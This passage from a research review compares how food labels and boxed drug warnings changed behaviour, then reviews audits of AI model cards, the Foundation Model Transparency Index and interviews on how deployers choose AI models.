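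Producers responded most strongly to the labelling of trans fat, an artificially hardened fat that was once common in baked goods and margarine and raises the risk of heart disease. Since January 2006, the FDA has required a separate line for it on the Nutrition Facts panel. In a 2019 meta-analysis of food labelling, Shangguan and colleagues estimated that labels reduced the trans fat in products by 64% and the sodium by 9%, though each estimate came from only a few studies.

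Makers could replace trans fat with other oils, and they had a clear target because a serving with less than half a gram could be labelled as containing none. But they were also under pressure from bad publicity about trans fat and from New York City's vote in December 2006 to restrict it in restaurants, so labels may not account for the whole 64%.

### Taxes, bans and publicity in Chile

Chile changed its tax on sugary drinks in October 2014, less than two years before the warnings appeared. Taillie and colleagues adjusted for this. They also still found a significant reduction in calories from drinks when they used their shortest baseline, which began in January 2015, after the tax change. The tax is therefore unlikely to explain the whole reduction.

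The effects of the advertising and school bans are harder to separate from those of the warnings, because all three applied to the same products. Television advertisements for "high in" foods fell by 63% in the second phase, according to a study that Taillie and colleagues cite. A manufacturer that cut the sugar in a children's cereal could avoid the warning, keep advertising to children and keep selling in schools. The warnings may therefore account for only part of the recipe changes.

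There is better evidence that the warnings themselves affected shoppers, apart from any effect that publicity about the law had on demand for unhealthy food. Before the deadline, packages with warnings reached some stores earlier than others. Araya and colleagues, whose study Barahona and colleagues describe, used these differences to separate the effect of the warnings from that of the news, which was much the same across the country. The warnings reduced demand for cereals but not for chocolates or cookies, which most people probably already knew were unhealthy.

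Publicity also wouldn't easily explain why the lasting losses fell on the cereals that people had wrongly considered low in calories. These findings are good evidence that the warnings changed what shoppers bought, at least for cereals. Researchers have no equally good comparison for manufacturers, because the law gave every large manufacturer the same reasons to change its recipes at the same time.

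### Choosing a threshold, and the US proposal

If manufacturers respond to a label, the best threshold may differ from the one that informs shoppers best. Barahona, Otero and Otero tested this in a simpler version of their model that covered only sugar in cereals. If manufacturers didn't change their recipes, the best threshold was 16.5 grams of sugar per 100 grams, because it gave shoppers the most useful information. When manufacturers could change their recipes, the best threshold was 8.5 grams, which gave them a reason to cut more sugar and increased shoppers' gain by 20%.

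In the same model, a sugar tax reduced sugar intake by 31% more than labels did, but shoppers' overall gain was 29.5% smaller because they paid more for their cereal. Taxes do better than labels when people already know a food is unhealthy but struggle to resist it, since a warning gives them no new information.

The FDA's proposed Nutrition Info box was still not final in December 2026, and the US government may choose a different approach. *Kennedy signals new course for food labels* (Crawford, 2026) reported in June that the health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., expected a federal definition of ultra-processed food to lead to major changes in front-of-pack labels. Ultra-processed food usually means industrial products made with ingredients that people rarely use at home. The government's definition, released in early December, focuses on ingredient lists (Zimmerman, 2026, *Trump admin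 releases first federal definition of ultraprocessed foods*).

An ingredient-based label could encourage different recipes from those in Chile, where purchases of sweeteners in drinks rose after the first phase. Manufacturers can remove a Chilean sugar warning by replacing sugar with a sweetener, but under an ingredient-based label the sweetener might also count against the product. Several countries that adopted warnings after Chile have added a warning for sweeteners.

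## Prescribing records: whether professionals act on drug warnings

Boxed warnings are the closest match for model cards among food and medicine labels, because doctors, like many deployers, are trained and make decisions for other people. Doctors also have a legal reason to heed warnings, since patients can sue them if a decision goes badly wrong.

Researchers can measure how doctors respond to drug warnings without asking them. Health insurers record the prescriptions they pay for, along with patients' diagnoses and other medicines. Researchers can use these records to count how many patients received a drug that the regulator had advised against for people like them.

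### The cisapride warnings

Cisapride (Propulsid), a treatment for severe night-time heartburn, could disturb the heart's rhythm, sometimes fatally, in patients who had certain other diseases or took certain other medicines. In June 1998 the FDA declared the drug contraindicated for all these patients and added the contraindications to its boxed warning. The manufacturer told doctors in a "Dear Health Care Professional" letter.

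In *Contraindicated use of cisapride*, Smalley, Shatin and colleagues (2000) compared the year before this action with the year after. They used the records of two managed care organisations, which insure people and organise their treatment, and one state's Medicaid programme, which covers people on low incomes. The records included 24,840 cisapride users in the first year and 22,459 in the second.

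| Insurer | Users with a contraindication, year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Managed care organisation A | 26% | 24% |
| Managed care organisation B | 30% | 28% |
| State Medicaid programme | 60% | 58% |

After the warning, unsafe use of cisapride fell by only about 2 patients in every 100. Smalley and colleagues also found only minor reductions among patients who started the drug after the warning, so doctors' reluctance to take patients off a drug that seemed to suit them is unlikely to be the whole explanation.

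In about half of the dangerous combinations, the same doctor prescribed both drugs, according to Worst Pills, Best Pills, a newsletter from Public Citizen. Some doctors may not have known what else their patients were taking, but that can't explain every case. The same pharmacy dispensed both drugs in 89% of cases, so pharmacists missed many of the combinations too.

*Drug Utilization of Cisapride and Contraindicated Drugs* (2000) reports a larger effect. In another managed care population, the proportion of overlapping prescriptions for cisapride and a contraindicated drug fell by 15% after an earlier warning in October 1995, and by 30% after the one in June 1998. The two studies may be compatible, because this one counted only dangerous drug combinations, while Smalley and colleagues also counted patients with diseases that made cisapride dangerous. If 7 in every 100 users had been taking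 a contraindicated drug, a 30% fall would have removed about 2 of them, which equals the whole reduction Smalley and colleagues found.

By the end of 1999, 341 cisapride users had been reported to have heart rhythm problems, and 80 of them had died, according to Pharmaceutical Online's *Janssen to Stop Marketing Cisapride* (2000). Most of those harmed seem to have been patients the warnings were meant to protect. Pharmaceutical Executive's *FDA* (2000) reports that about 85% of an earlier set of 270 reports involved people with identifiable risks.

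The FDA then told doctors to use cisapride only as a last resort and only after an electrocardiogram, a recording of the heart's electrical activity (Gottlieb, 2000, *FDA tells doctors to use heartburn drug as last resort*). In March 2000 the manufacturer announced that it would stop marketing the drug in July.

### How often doctors prescribe against boxed warnings

Cisapride may have been an unusually bad case. Lasser, Seger and colleagues (2006) examined the records of 324,548 outpatients in the Boston area who received a prescription in 2002. Only 2,354 of them (0.7%) received a drug in violation of its boxed warning.

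That percentage is low partly because most of the patients received no drug with a boxed warning. According to California Healthline's *Doctors Prescribe Treatments Despite Blackbox Warnings*, 33,778 did, so doctors went against the warning for about 7% of those patients. Violations were more likely for patients who were 75 or older, took many medicines, or had many medical problems. Some violations may have been deliberate, since a doctor can decide that a drug is worth the risk for a particular patient. The records don't show the doctors' reasoning.

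Fewer than 1% of the patients who received a drug in violation of its warning had an adverse event as a result. A doctor could therefore ignore warnings for years without seeing a patient harmed, and might conclude that the warnings are too cautious. A hospital that uses an AI model outside its intended uses could draw the same conclusion about the model's documentation after a few months without incident.

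Doctors followed warnings much less often when they had to order a test. *FDA drug prescribing warnings* (Wagner and colleagues, 2006) covered ten US health plans, where about 217,000 members had received at least one of 19 drugs with boxed warnings. According to Relias Media's *Doctors often ignore 'black box' warnings on drugs*, 49.6% of the prescriptions that should have come with a laboratory test at the start of treatment had none. The true figure may be somewhat lower, because insurance records can miss tests that a hospital or clinic didn't bill separately.

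More than 40% of outpatients in these plans received a drug with a boxed warning within 30 months, according to *Physician compliance with medication black box warnings is mixed*, a US government summary. Doctors who see the strongest available warning that often may pay less attention to each one.

### Which instructions doctors follow

The main review of FDA warnings, by Dusetzina, Higashi and colleagues (2012), covers 49 studies published between 1990 and 2010 on 16 drugs or drug classes. Dusetzina had already presented the results by type of instruction in *Impact of FDA Risk Communications on Health Care Utilization and Health Behaviors* (2011).

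| What the FDA advised | How practice changed |
|---|---|
| Monitor patients or order tests | No large or lasting increase, even after repeated advice |
| Avoid prescribing the drug with certain others | Gradual falls, mostly after more than a year or repeated warnings |
| Avoid the drug in certain patients | Falls among those patients, but also among others |
| Use the drug with general caution | Very different responses from one drug to another |

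The studies differed too much for the reviewers to calculate an average effect. A third of them were about antidepressants, so the table depends heavily on one class of drugs. Still, it suggests doctors find it easier to stop doing something than to start. Advice to monitor patients generally led doctors to prescribe less of the drug, but increased monitoring only modestly and briefly.

A newer review found similarly mixed results in Europe, where manufacturers and regulators also send safety letters to health professionals. De Vries, Denig and colleagues (2025), in *Mixed Impact of Direct Healthcare Professional Communications When Considering Proximal Outcomes*, reviewed 60 publications on 31 letters. They could score 82 outcomes, such as a change in prescribing or in what doctors knew. At least three-quarters of the analyses showed a significant change in the intended direction for 30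 of these outcomes, and fewer than a quarter did for 24. Letters about fatal risks worked no better than letters about milder ones, though this comparison covered only 22 safety issues.

This scoring method counts a tiny change as a success if it is statistically significant, and may count a large change in a small study as a failure. *Prescribing Variation in General Practices in England* points out that simple before-and-after comparisons may exaggerate a warning's effect because they ignore existing trends, and that more rigorous studies tend to find smaller or more mixed effects.

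Some of the studies that de Vries and colleagues reviewed tracked several instructions from the same letter. The table shows the number of analyses in which prescribing or monitoring changed significantly as intended.

| Drug and place | Change the dose | Avoid certain other drugs | Avoid in certain patients | Monitor patients |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Domperidone, for nausea (five countries) | 5 of 5 | 4 of 10 | 11 of 24 | – |
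| Citalopram and escitalopram, for depression (Germany) | 2 of 2 | 0 of 4 | – | – |
| Flupirtine, for pain (Germany) | 1 of 1 | – | 0 of 4 | 0 of 1 |

Doctors seem to have followed new dose limits more reliably than other instructions, probably because a doctor can apply a dose limit while writing the prescription, but has to check the patient's records to find another drug or a disease that makes the prescription dangerous. The numbers are small, so the pattern is only plausible. If it holds for AI, a hospital would be more likely to change one setting in its sepsis predictor than to start measuring every month how many cases the predictor misses.

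Doctors don't always act on risks they know about. Valproate, an epilepsy drug, can cause severe disabilities in children whose mothers take it during pregnancy. De Vries and colleagues describe a survey in which doctors knew the risks and the required precautions well, especially if they remembered receiving the letter about them. But when the same researchers studied prescriptions, they concluded that the measures had only a limited effect.

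### Antidepressants for young people

The warning on antidepressants had a much larger effect, but not the one the FDA intended. In 2003 the FDA began to advise that these drugs might increase suicidal thoughts and behaviour in children and adolescents, and in October 2004 it ordered a boxed warning. In the 23 trials it had pooled, the odds of such thoughts or behaviour were 1.71 times as high on antidepressants as on a placebo (95% confidence interval 1.14 to 2.77). Nobody in the trials died by suicide. The FDA wanted doctors to monitor young patients more closely, but didn't tell them to stop prescribing.

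In *Changes in antidepressant use by young people and suicidal behavior*, Lu, Zhang and colleagues (2014) studied records from 11 US health plans with about 7.5 million members aged 10 to 64. They projected the pre-warning trends forward and compared them with what had happened by the end of 2006. As a stand-in for suicide attempts, they counted hospital and emergency treatment for poisoning by psychotropic drugs (drugs that act on the mind, such as tranquillisers).

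| Age | Antidepressant use, compared with the earlier trend | Psychotropic drug poisonings | Suicides |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10–17 | 31.0% lower | 21.7% higher | No change |
| 18–29 | 24.3% lower | 33.7% higher | No change |
| 30–64 | 14.5% lower | 5.2% higher, possibly by chance | No change |

The warning didn't cover anyone over 17 until 2007, so the falls in the two older groups look like spillover. Lu and colleagues had included the oldest group as a comparison, but it was affected too. *Unintended Effects of Communicating About Drug Safety Issues*, a review of 26 studies, found that the most common unintended effect of safety messages was that people used less of a drug or stopped using it.

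Lu and colleagues measured the fall among adolescents against a rising trend. If the rise had continued, about 2.2% of adolescents would have received an antidepressant in a given quarter, but just over 1.5% did. Spielmans, Spence-Sing and Parry (2020), who defend the warning, object in *Duty to Warn* that use changed by less than a percentage point and levelled off more than it plummeted. Both descriptions fit the data, because use can end up well below a rising trend without falling much itself.

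These figures count medicines that pharmacies dispensed, so they reflect the decisions of parents who refused treatment for a child or never sought it, as well as doctors' behaviour. Newspapers and television covered the warnings heavily, often through frightening individual stories.

In *Intended And Unintended Outcomes After FDA Pediatric Antidepressant Warnings*, Soumerai and colleagues (2024) reviewed 34 studies and relied on the 11 with the strongest designs. Only one of those 11 measured whether doctors monitored young patients more closely, and it found no evidence that they did. Several found that fewer young people received mental health care.

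### Whether the antidepressant warning caused harm

Soumerai and colleagues also found marked increases in drug poisonings and suicide deaths after care declined, and they want the FDA to reconsider the warning. Soumerai co-authored the study by Lu and colleagues, so the review isn't an independent check on it.

The main objection to that study is that it used poisonings to represent suicide attempts. Lu and colleagues defended the measure with an earlier validation study in which about 80% of such poisonings were suicide attempts. Spielmans and colleagues point out that this figure came from Canadian patients, and that the same study found only 67% among Americans. The measure also missed about 60% of suicide attempts. Two of the validation study's researchers criticised Lu and colleagues for relying on it, and listed five other sources of data that showed no increase in attempts or suicides.

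Lu and colleagues replied that a measure that misses many attempts can still show whether attempts increased, even if it can't show how common they are. This is true only if the measure keeps missing the same share. It would mislead if accidental overdoses were rising at the same time, and accidental poisonings with stimulants were rising. Lu and colleagues' own check also gives some reason for doubt, because when they counted poisonings by any drug, the increase among adolescents shrank to 13.9%, and the increase among young adults, which had been the largest, disappeared.

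Spielmans and colleagues also think it illogical that fewer prescriptions would lead to more overdoses, since patients would have fewer pills to take. This objection is weaker, because most of the poisonings involved tranquillisers, which people could still get.

The evidence on suicide deaths has similar problems. An influential 2007 study by Gibbons and colleagues linked the warnings to a 14% rise in youth suicides in the United States between 2003 and 2004. But the boxed warning came only in October 2004, and the further rise the researchers predicted for 2005 didn't happen. Spielmans and colleagues cite later years in which prescriptions and youth suicides rose together, but national trends are weak evidence of whether antidepressants cause or prevent suicides.

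The evidence is therefore strong that antidepressant use fell, but much weaker that the fall led to suicide attempts or deaths. The dispute continued in October 2026, when Dawson and Pies argued in *What Do Patient-Level Studies Tell Us About Antidepressants and Suicide Risk?* that antidepressants protect adults overall and don't increase suicide deaths among younger people. The same month, the UK medicines regulator, MHRA (2026), announced new and updated safety information for patients taking antidepressants.

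### Warnings backed by restrictions

A regulator or health service can also make it harder to prescribe a drug unsafely. After cisapride left the ordinary market, patients could get it only through a special programme. Public Citizen says the plan was for doctors to certify that the patient had had an electrocardiogram, had tried other treatments and was taking none of 41 contraindicated drugs. These were largely the same precautions as in the warnings, but now a doctor who skipped them couldn't get the drug.

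Researchers in Valencia, Spain, compared a warning with stronger measures. Doctors there were writing about 1,800 prescriptions a week for fast-acting fentanyl, a powerful opioid, to treat pain not caused by cancer, an unapproved use. The regional health service twice had doctors review these prescriptions, and the second time it also made the drug harder to prescribe for such pain. *Impact of Three Safety Interventions Targeting Off-Label Use of Immediate-Release Fentanyl* reports that the second review produced a steadier fall in these prescriptions, but only while the review lasted.

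Prescriptions rose after a national safety warning. The researchers suspect that the rise came from doctors returning to old habits once the obstacles had gone, and that the warning had little effect. Prescriptions for this use still fell overall between 2015 and 2018, to about 1,400 a week.

This evidence covers only one region and one drug, and there is little other evidence. Since 2007 the FDA has required some manufacturers to run safety programmes, which can include getting patients' formal consent. *End of an era of administering erythropoiesis stimulating agents*, a study of anaemia drugs for cancer patients, notes that no earlier research had measured how these consent requirements changed the use of a drug.

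Stronger measures can also do more damage if the warning proves too cautious. After early FDA warnings about varenicline, a drug that helps people stop smoking, the US veterans' health service added its own safety measures, and prescriptions fell. *Varenicline and Nicotine Replacement Use Associated With US Food and Drug Administration* suggests that the drop may have harmed public health, presumably because some people went on smoking. The study couldn't separate the effects of the FDA's warnings and the health service's measures. In Medicaid, use of the drug fell by 38%.

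### Specific advice, alternatives and publicity

Warnings seem to work better when they specify an action. *Differential Impact of Two Risk Communications on Antipsychotic Prescribing* compares warnings from 2004 and 2009 in Scotland about giving antipsychotic drugs to older people with dementia. The evidence that prescribing fell is much stronger for the 2004 warning. De Vries and colleagues classify the 2009 warning as making doctors aware of a risk without recommending a specific action. The two warnings also reached doctors in different ways, so wording may not be the only reason for the difference.

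Dusetzina found that use of a drug fell faster when doctors had an alternative, and that warnings changed treatment more often for new patients than for those already taking the drug. Both findings make sense, since switching a patient who is doing well carries its own risks. A hospital might likewise be more likely to act on a model card before it buys a sepsis predictor than after staff have built their routines around it.

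Publicity can change prescribing before any official warning arrives. In Canada, use of the diabetes drug rosiglitazone fell substantially between May and October 2007, after a widely reported analysis linked it to heart attacks. An official warning letter followed in November, but *Rosiglitazone use and associated adverse event rates in Canada* couldn't establish whether the letter had any further effect.

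The effects of publicity may not last. *A 10-Year Analysis of the Effects of Media Coverage of Regulatory Warnings* found that use of common antidepressants in the Netherlands and Britain changed during periods of intense coverage but still doubled between 2000 and 2010.

Alarming doctors also doesn't necessarily protect the right patients. After a European letter about blood clots from a hormonal medicine containing cyproterone, doctors prescribed less of it, but patients who shouldn't have been taking it made up as large a share of users as before. A deployer told only that a model is "unsafe" might similarly abandon a good use along with a bad one.

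Dusetzina found that patients and physicians were largely unaware of the specific advice in drug warnings. One remedy is to show the advice when doctors make prescribing decisions. *How direct healthcare professional communications are operationalised by general practitioners*, a survey in Ireland, suggests building alerts into patients' electronic records and settling whether the family doctor or the hospital is responsible for acting on a warning letter.

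Lasser and colleagues wanted the FDA to write boxed warnings in terms a computer can check, according to Managed Healthcare Executive's *Study finds <1% of prescriptions that violate black box warnings*. A hospital could similarly have its software enforce the limits in a model card, for example by withholding the sepsis score for patients who have just had surgery.

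## Audits of model cards and datasheets: what a deployer would find in them

A hospital can enforce a limit from a model card only if the developer wrote it down. Researchers have audited published cards, mostly on Hugging Face, a website where people share and download AI models. Almost every popular model there now has a card, but many cards lack the facts a deployer would need to judge whether a use is appropriate or to choose a safeguard.

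### Safety words in 500 model cards

*Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most downloaded models on Hugging Face as of 11 January 2026. Anyone can run these models on their own computers, so the developer usually can't see how people use them or step in when something goes wrong.

| What came with the model | Models | Share |
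|---|---|---|
| A model card of any kind | 498 | 99.6% |
| An explicit licence | 425 | 85.0% |
| Safety information | 376 | 75.2% |
| An acceptable use policy, listing forbidden or restricted uses | 106 | 21.2% |

The figure for safety information is probably too high, because it seems to come from a keyword search. The researchers searched the cards for words in 12 categories of risk, taken from a US government framework. "Capabilities" counts as a mention of both chemical, biological or nuclear dangers and information security. "Environment" counts as a mention of environmental impact, although programmers also use the word for a software set-up. The phrase "improved reasoning capabilities in any coding environment" would be enough to count a card in three categories. This may be why chemical, biological and nuclear dangers ranked second among the 12, with 256 models, compared with 183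 for bias.

The search can also miss useful warnings, because the list doesn't include "risk", "limitation" or "safety". It would not count the sentence "Do not use this model for medical advice, because it is often wrong".

Counting words works better for comparing developers, since the same flaws affect all of them. Meta's and Google's cards contained more of the keywords than the cards for Alibaba's Qwen models. Downloads didn't predict the number of keywords, so developers don't seem to write more about safety when more people depend on their models. But all 500 models were popular, so the pattern might be different across the whole site.

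Chae and colleagues did not count Alibaba's usage policy for Qwen because neither the model cards nor the licences mention it. Qwen models make up 19.2% of the sample, so counting them would raise the share of models with a use policy from about 20% to about 40%. The lower figure is the right one for a deployer who reads only the card.

Where cards did discuss safety, the researchers often found general disclaimers, such as that a model "may generate harmful content", with no account of what the developer had tested or when the model had failed. Because that warning is true of almost any language model, it can't help a deployer choose between two models or decide what to check. Doctors similarly had little to act on when a drug warning named a risk but recommended no action. Chae and colleagues are arguing for a new safety template and new licences, so they have a reason to emphasise gaps,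 but earlier audits found similar gaps.

### The sections developers skipped

*What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) is the largest audit so far. It used data from October 2022, when Hugging Face hosted 74,970 models. Fewer than half of them had a card, but those that did accounted for 90.5% of downloads. The rise to 99.6% is smaller than it looks, because the newer audit covered only heavily downloaded models.

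Liang and colleagues used software to detect which sections each of 32,111 model cards contained. They also ran an experiment in which they added cards to models.

| Section | All cards | Cards for the 100 most downloaded models |
|---|---|---|
| Training | 74.3% | 81% |
| Limitations | 17.4% | 39% |
| Evaluation | 15.4% | 47% |
| Citation | 14.4% | 67% |
| Environmental impact | 2.0% | 9% |

Developers were most likely to describe how they trained the model, which mainly helps other developers who want to build on it. A deployer needs the limitations and test results more, and most cards had neither. Training may be easier to write about. In a study Hugging Face ran with its own users, limitations and uses were the hardest sections to write.

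Sections that were present could also contain little. Only 27.2% of the limitations sections discussed limits of the model itself, so only about one card in 20 did. Among sections on uses, 58.2% described the task the model was built for and 8.1% described uses to avoid. Evaluation sections tended to give one score for a whole test dataset. For the smile detector in the original model card proposal, such a score would have hidden the errors on older men.

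The average card was 191 words long, far shorter than the one to two pages that Mitchell and colleagues had proposed. Cards for the 100 most downloaded models averaged 521 words.

About 85% of the environmental sections matched text that two automatic model-building tools insert, so software wrote most of them. Environmental and training sections were appearing in a growing share of cards, while the other sections were becoming less common. Automation can evidently fill a section with a number the software already has, such as an estimate of carbon emissions, but it is harder to see how a tool could fill in uses the developer never thought about.

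Chae and colleagues didn't measure the same sections as the other audit, so we can't tell from the two whether developers have become better at describing limitations. Neither audit covers the documents a hospital would get when it buys a sepsis predictor from a software company, and those may be better or worse than the ones audited.

### What the guidelines ask for and the cards leave out

Another way to audit cards is to start with what they ought to contain. In *Model Cards Revisited*, Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej (2025) read 26 AI ethics guidelines, three proposed formats for AI documents and three earlier audits, and listed 43 things a developer should explain. They then read ten model cards closely. Five came from a group the earlier audits had praised, and five belonged to models trending on Hugging Face in early 2025.

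Together, the five praised cards covered 13 of the 43 requirements, and the five trending cards covered 11. A single card would usually cover fewer. Almost all ten cards described intended uses, and all described the quality of the training or test results in some way. Fewer described limitations or unsuitable uses, though some were specific. One card ruled out using the model for fact-checking, and another ruled out using it to make decisions without human involvement.

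Several of the missing items would help a deployer choose safeguards. None of the ten cards explained how a person could oversee or override the model's predictions, or how the developer would monitor the model's accuracy over time. None of the trending cards recommended ways for users to reduce risks. Some of the praised cards did, but part of their advice was to carry out a further risk assessment, which leaves the deployer to identify the risks.

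Ten cards are too few to estimate how common each gap is, and the list of 43 items is a poor measure of how useful a card is to deployers. It includes how people can have their data deleted and how the model might benefit the environment, neither of which would help a hospital decide where to use a sepsis predictor. Puhlfürß and colleagues suspect that developers treat cards partly as marketing. That would explain why the cards cover abilities well and fairness hardly at all. The time it takes to test for fairness could also explain it.

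### What the largest AI companies disclose

Hobbyists and students write some of the model cards on Hugging Face. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, compiled by researchers at Stanford and other universities, covers large companies that build general-purpose models. Its third edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 companies on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they disclose. The researchers looked at everything each company had published, and seven companies also filled in a report for them. A deployer who opened only the model card might therefore find less than the researchers did.

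| What the company disclosed about its main model | Companies out of 13 |
|---|---|
| Which uses it permits and prohibits | 13 |
| Results of tests of the model's abilities | 12 |
| Which risks it considered | 9 |
| Which protections it trained into the model | 8 |
| Results of risk tests, at the time of release | 4 |
| Evidence on how well its protections work | 3 |
| How far the test questions overlap with the training data | 0 |

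Use policies do well in this table, but they only set out what the company allows, while a deployer usually needs to know how the model fails. A clinic may be allowed to use a model to summarise patients' letters and still not know how often the summaries leave out an allergy. Companies mostly publish their rules and impressive test results, and much less about failures. Wan and colleagues think that fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from reporting risks. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) describes a similar imbalance, with developers of leading models rarely reporting results on tests of responsible AI, which covers areas such as fairness and privacy.

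The last row of the table makes the second row less informative. A model that saw the test questions during training can score well without being good at the task. If no company discloses how much its training data overlaps with the test data, a deployer can't tell how far to trust the scores.

Companies did better on advice for the organisations that build on their models. They earned 75% of the available points for disclosing protections that deployers can use, including ways to resist deliberate attacks and general guidance on responsible use. Companies earn a point if the guidance exists, whether or not it suits a particular deployer.

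Companies disclose the least about data. On average, the 13 companies earned 15% of the points available for describing the size, languages and subject matter of their training data or letting outsiders examine it, and eight earned none. Gebru and colleagues designed datasheets to record these kinds of facts. A deployer serving Welsh speakers, for example, would want to know how much Welsh was in the training data, and would have to test most of these models to find out.

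The average total score fell from 58 in 2024 to 41 in 2025. Wan and colleagues conclude that transparency has declined, but they had also made the index harder. Only 9 of the 100 questions stayed the same, and the new ones require more specific answers. The number of companies that filled in reports also fell, from 14 to 7. Some of the decline is real, since a few companies stopped publishing information they used to publish, but the 17-point drop is not a good estimate of its size.

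The three companies with the highest scores, IBM (95), Writer (72) and AI21 Labs (66), sell mainly to other businesses. Business customers take on some of a model's risks when they build it into their own products, so they have more reason than ordinary users to demand information. If this explains the high scores, deployers already influence what developers write. But the index includes only four such companies, and the fourth, Amazon, scored 39.

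### How long system cards have become

The system cards of leading laboratories are too long, unlike the average Hugging Face card in 2022, which was too short to hold much. *Model cards...collect 'em all?* (Campsie, Hall and wisdom, 2026) covers 22 recent model and system cards totalling about 476,000 words. The system cards averaged about 30,700 words, 16 times as many as the average Medication Guide. Reading one at 250 words a minute would take about two hours.

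Anthropic's model cards are the longest on average. Its June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 runs to 319 pages, according to *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, an online review whose author admits to skipping parts of the card. OpenAI's longest card in the collection, for GPT-6 Astra, has about 28,000 words, according to Free Systems' *Model Cards*.

A long card can still leave out basic facts. *Behold Mythos!*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, lists the two Anthropic models' size, design, training data and training methods as undisclosed. Much of the text covers subjects that matter more to governments and safety researchers than to most deployers. For example, the card that Anthropic published in September for the next versions reports several tests of how well the models can hack. Those results are important for deciding whether to release a model, but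 they won't help a clinic that wants to summarise letters.

The documents can also change after publication. The changelog in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 lists corrections made two days after release. One correction was that Fable 5 had done best on a test called Vending-Bench at the "high" effort setting, not "max" as originally reported. A deployer who read only the first version could have paid for a more expensive setting and got worse results.

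Campsie and colleagues found that laboratories often run different tests on their models, and that when they use the same test, they may give the model different tools or more time to reason. Two long model cards can therefore share few results that a buyer could fairly compare.

Deployers could ask an AI model to search the documents for them. Wan and colleagues tried this with an AI agent for six companies that hadn't filled in a report. On average, the agent found relevant information that the researchers had missed on 13 of 100 questions, and missed information that they had found on 8. It was best at finding facts scattered across many web pages. It did worse on questions about data and computing power, which the researchers think require close reading of a few documents, including model cards. It also returned irrelevant material that looked relevant, so experts had to check the results.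 Newer models would probably do better than the 2025 model the agent used, but they still couldn't find test results that developers never published.

### Reading one card as a deployer

In November 2026 OpenAI released a classifier that estimates whether an image shows child sexual abuse, along with a model card. According to *OpenAI's Model Card is a Great Step Forward for Child Safety* (Rodriguez, Matias and colleagues, 2026), the card covers the classifier's design, intended use, categories, training and test data, performance and known limitations. OpenAI trained and tested the classifier on material from past cases, with help from the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children. The article praises the card, but one of its writers, Margaret Mitchell, led the original model card proposal and so has a stake in the idea.

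Suppose a photo-sharing site wants to screen everything its users upload. It already uses hash matching, which compares each upload with digital fingerprints of known abuse images, so it can't detect new ones. The site has to decide whether the classifier is suitable and what else it needs.

The most useful figures in the card are the detection rates by race. The classifier flagged about 61% of the abuse images tagged as showing Black children, compared with 84.5% to 90.3% for the other groups. If the site's uploads resemble the test images, the site can use the classifier alongside its other checks, but it shouldn't assume that an unflagged image is safe.

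The card is less useful for working out how many staff the site needs to review flagged images. It describes the trade-off between recall (the share of abuse images that the classifier catches) and precision (the share of flagged images that really show abuse), but precision depends on how rare abuse images are among a site's uploads. Suppose a classifier catches 85% of abuse images and wrongly flags one harmless image in 1,000. If 100 of a million uploads show abuse, it flags 85 of them and about 1,000 harmless images, so 8% of the flags are correct. If 1,000 of the million show abuse, 46% are correct. The site would therefore have to estimate its own rate of abuse images before using a precision figure from elsewhere.

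Given these detection rates, the site could also lower the score at which it sends an image to a reviewer. This would catch more abuse of children in every group and create more false alarms. To know whether it would narrow the gap, the site would need detection rates for each group at the lower score. It would also help to know why the gap exists, which OpenAI still has to investigate.

A deployer can normally fill such gaps by testing the model on its own data. That is very difficult here because possessing these images is a crime in most countries, so the site can't simply collect a test set. It can count how many flagged images its reviewers confirm, but not how many the classifier missed. The developer's figures are therefore more valuable to the site than a sepsis predictor's figures are to a hospital, which can test the predictor on its old records.

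The site can't tell from the card whether another classifier would be better, because the makers of rival products don't publish cards. Rodriguez and colleagues think similar biases probably exist in those products. A buyer who saw OpenAI's 61% and no figure from a rival might still choose the rival, and other developers would then have good reason to go on publishing nothing.

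## Interviews and experiments with people who choose and deploy AI models

Researchers know much more about what model cards contain than about what deployers do with them. *Improving governance outcomes through AI documentation* (2024) reviewed 37 proposed formats for AI documents and 22 empirical studies of their use. It describes several ways these documents could improve decisions, for example by informing people about a system's risks, but concludes that obstacles inside organisations often hinder this. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026) write in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* that most methods for evaluating AI systems come without evidence that people can use them or that they work.

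Most of the direct evidence on model cards and datasheets comes from interviews. Two experiments compared outcomes with and without a document, but neither measured whether a deployer chose a more suitable use or added a safeguard.

### How people choose a model

Samson, Gornishka and colleagues (2026), in *From Values to Benchmarks*, interviewed 18 data scientists, product owners, managers and policymakers at the City of Amsterdam about how they choose language models for the city's own work. Depending on the project, product owners or policymakers may decide alongside engineers, and some teams wanted more political guidance on sensitive projects. Model documentation that only engineers can follow would therefore be no use to some of the people who decide.

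The interviewees struggled with leaderboards, which rank models by their scores on standard tests called benchmarks. Even technical staff were unfamiliar with particular benchmarks and couldn't tell what a score would mean for their own project. Samson and colleagues give the example of a policymaker who learns that a model scored 88% on MMLU, a widely used test of knowledge, and has to decide whether the model can draft letters to residents. Interviewees also predicted that raw scores would tempt them to pick the top model, even if another would work as well in practice and fit the city's values better.

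The team responded with an online overview of more than 30 models. It rates each model from one to five for accuracy and for flagging questions it can't answer, and uses symbols for bias and bars for energy use and cost. The overview resembles a front-of-pack label, so city staff might understand it well and still choose much as before, as French shoppers did with Nutri-Score.

Someone also has to decide which properties a summary should cover. Seven of the city's experts rated ten possible criteria, and inclusion scored highest. In a similar survey, 429 users of the city's internal chatbot cared most about quality and accuracy, and much less about inclusion or sustainability.

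For *The Trust Paradox* (2026), Sadeghi, Crisan and Lin interviewed eight computer science researchers, most of them doctoral students, about how they choose language models. Seven relied mainly on other people's recommendations, and one estimated that "90% of my usage is based on recommendation". Five had known little or nothing about leaderboards. Participants generally distrusted leaderboards but used them as a rough guide. One had picked ChatGPT because it was the first model to catch on in their lab, while another had read suppliers' technical documentation before choosing a model to analyse video.

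Eight academics recruited through one university department and personal contacts are too narrow a sample to show how most companies choose AI models. But people in other organisations probably ask their colleagues too, and a recommendation can leave out the conditions in which a model worked well. A doctor who tells a friend at another hospital that a sepsis predictor works well may not mention having used it only in intensive care.

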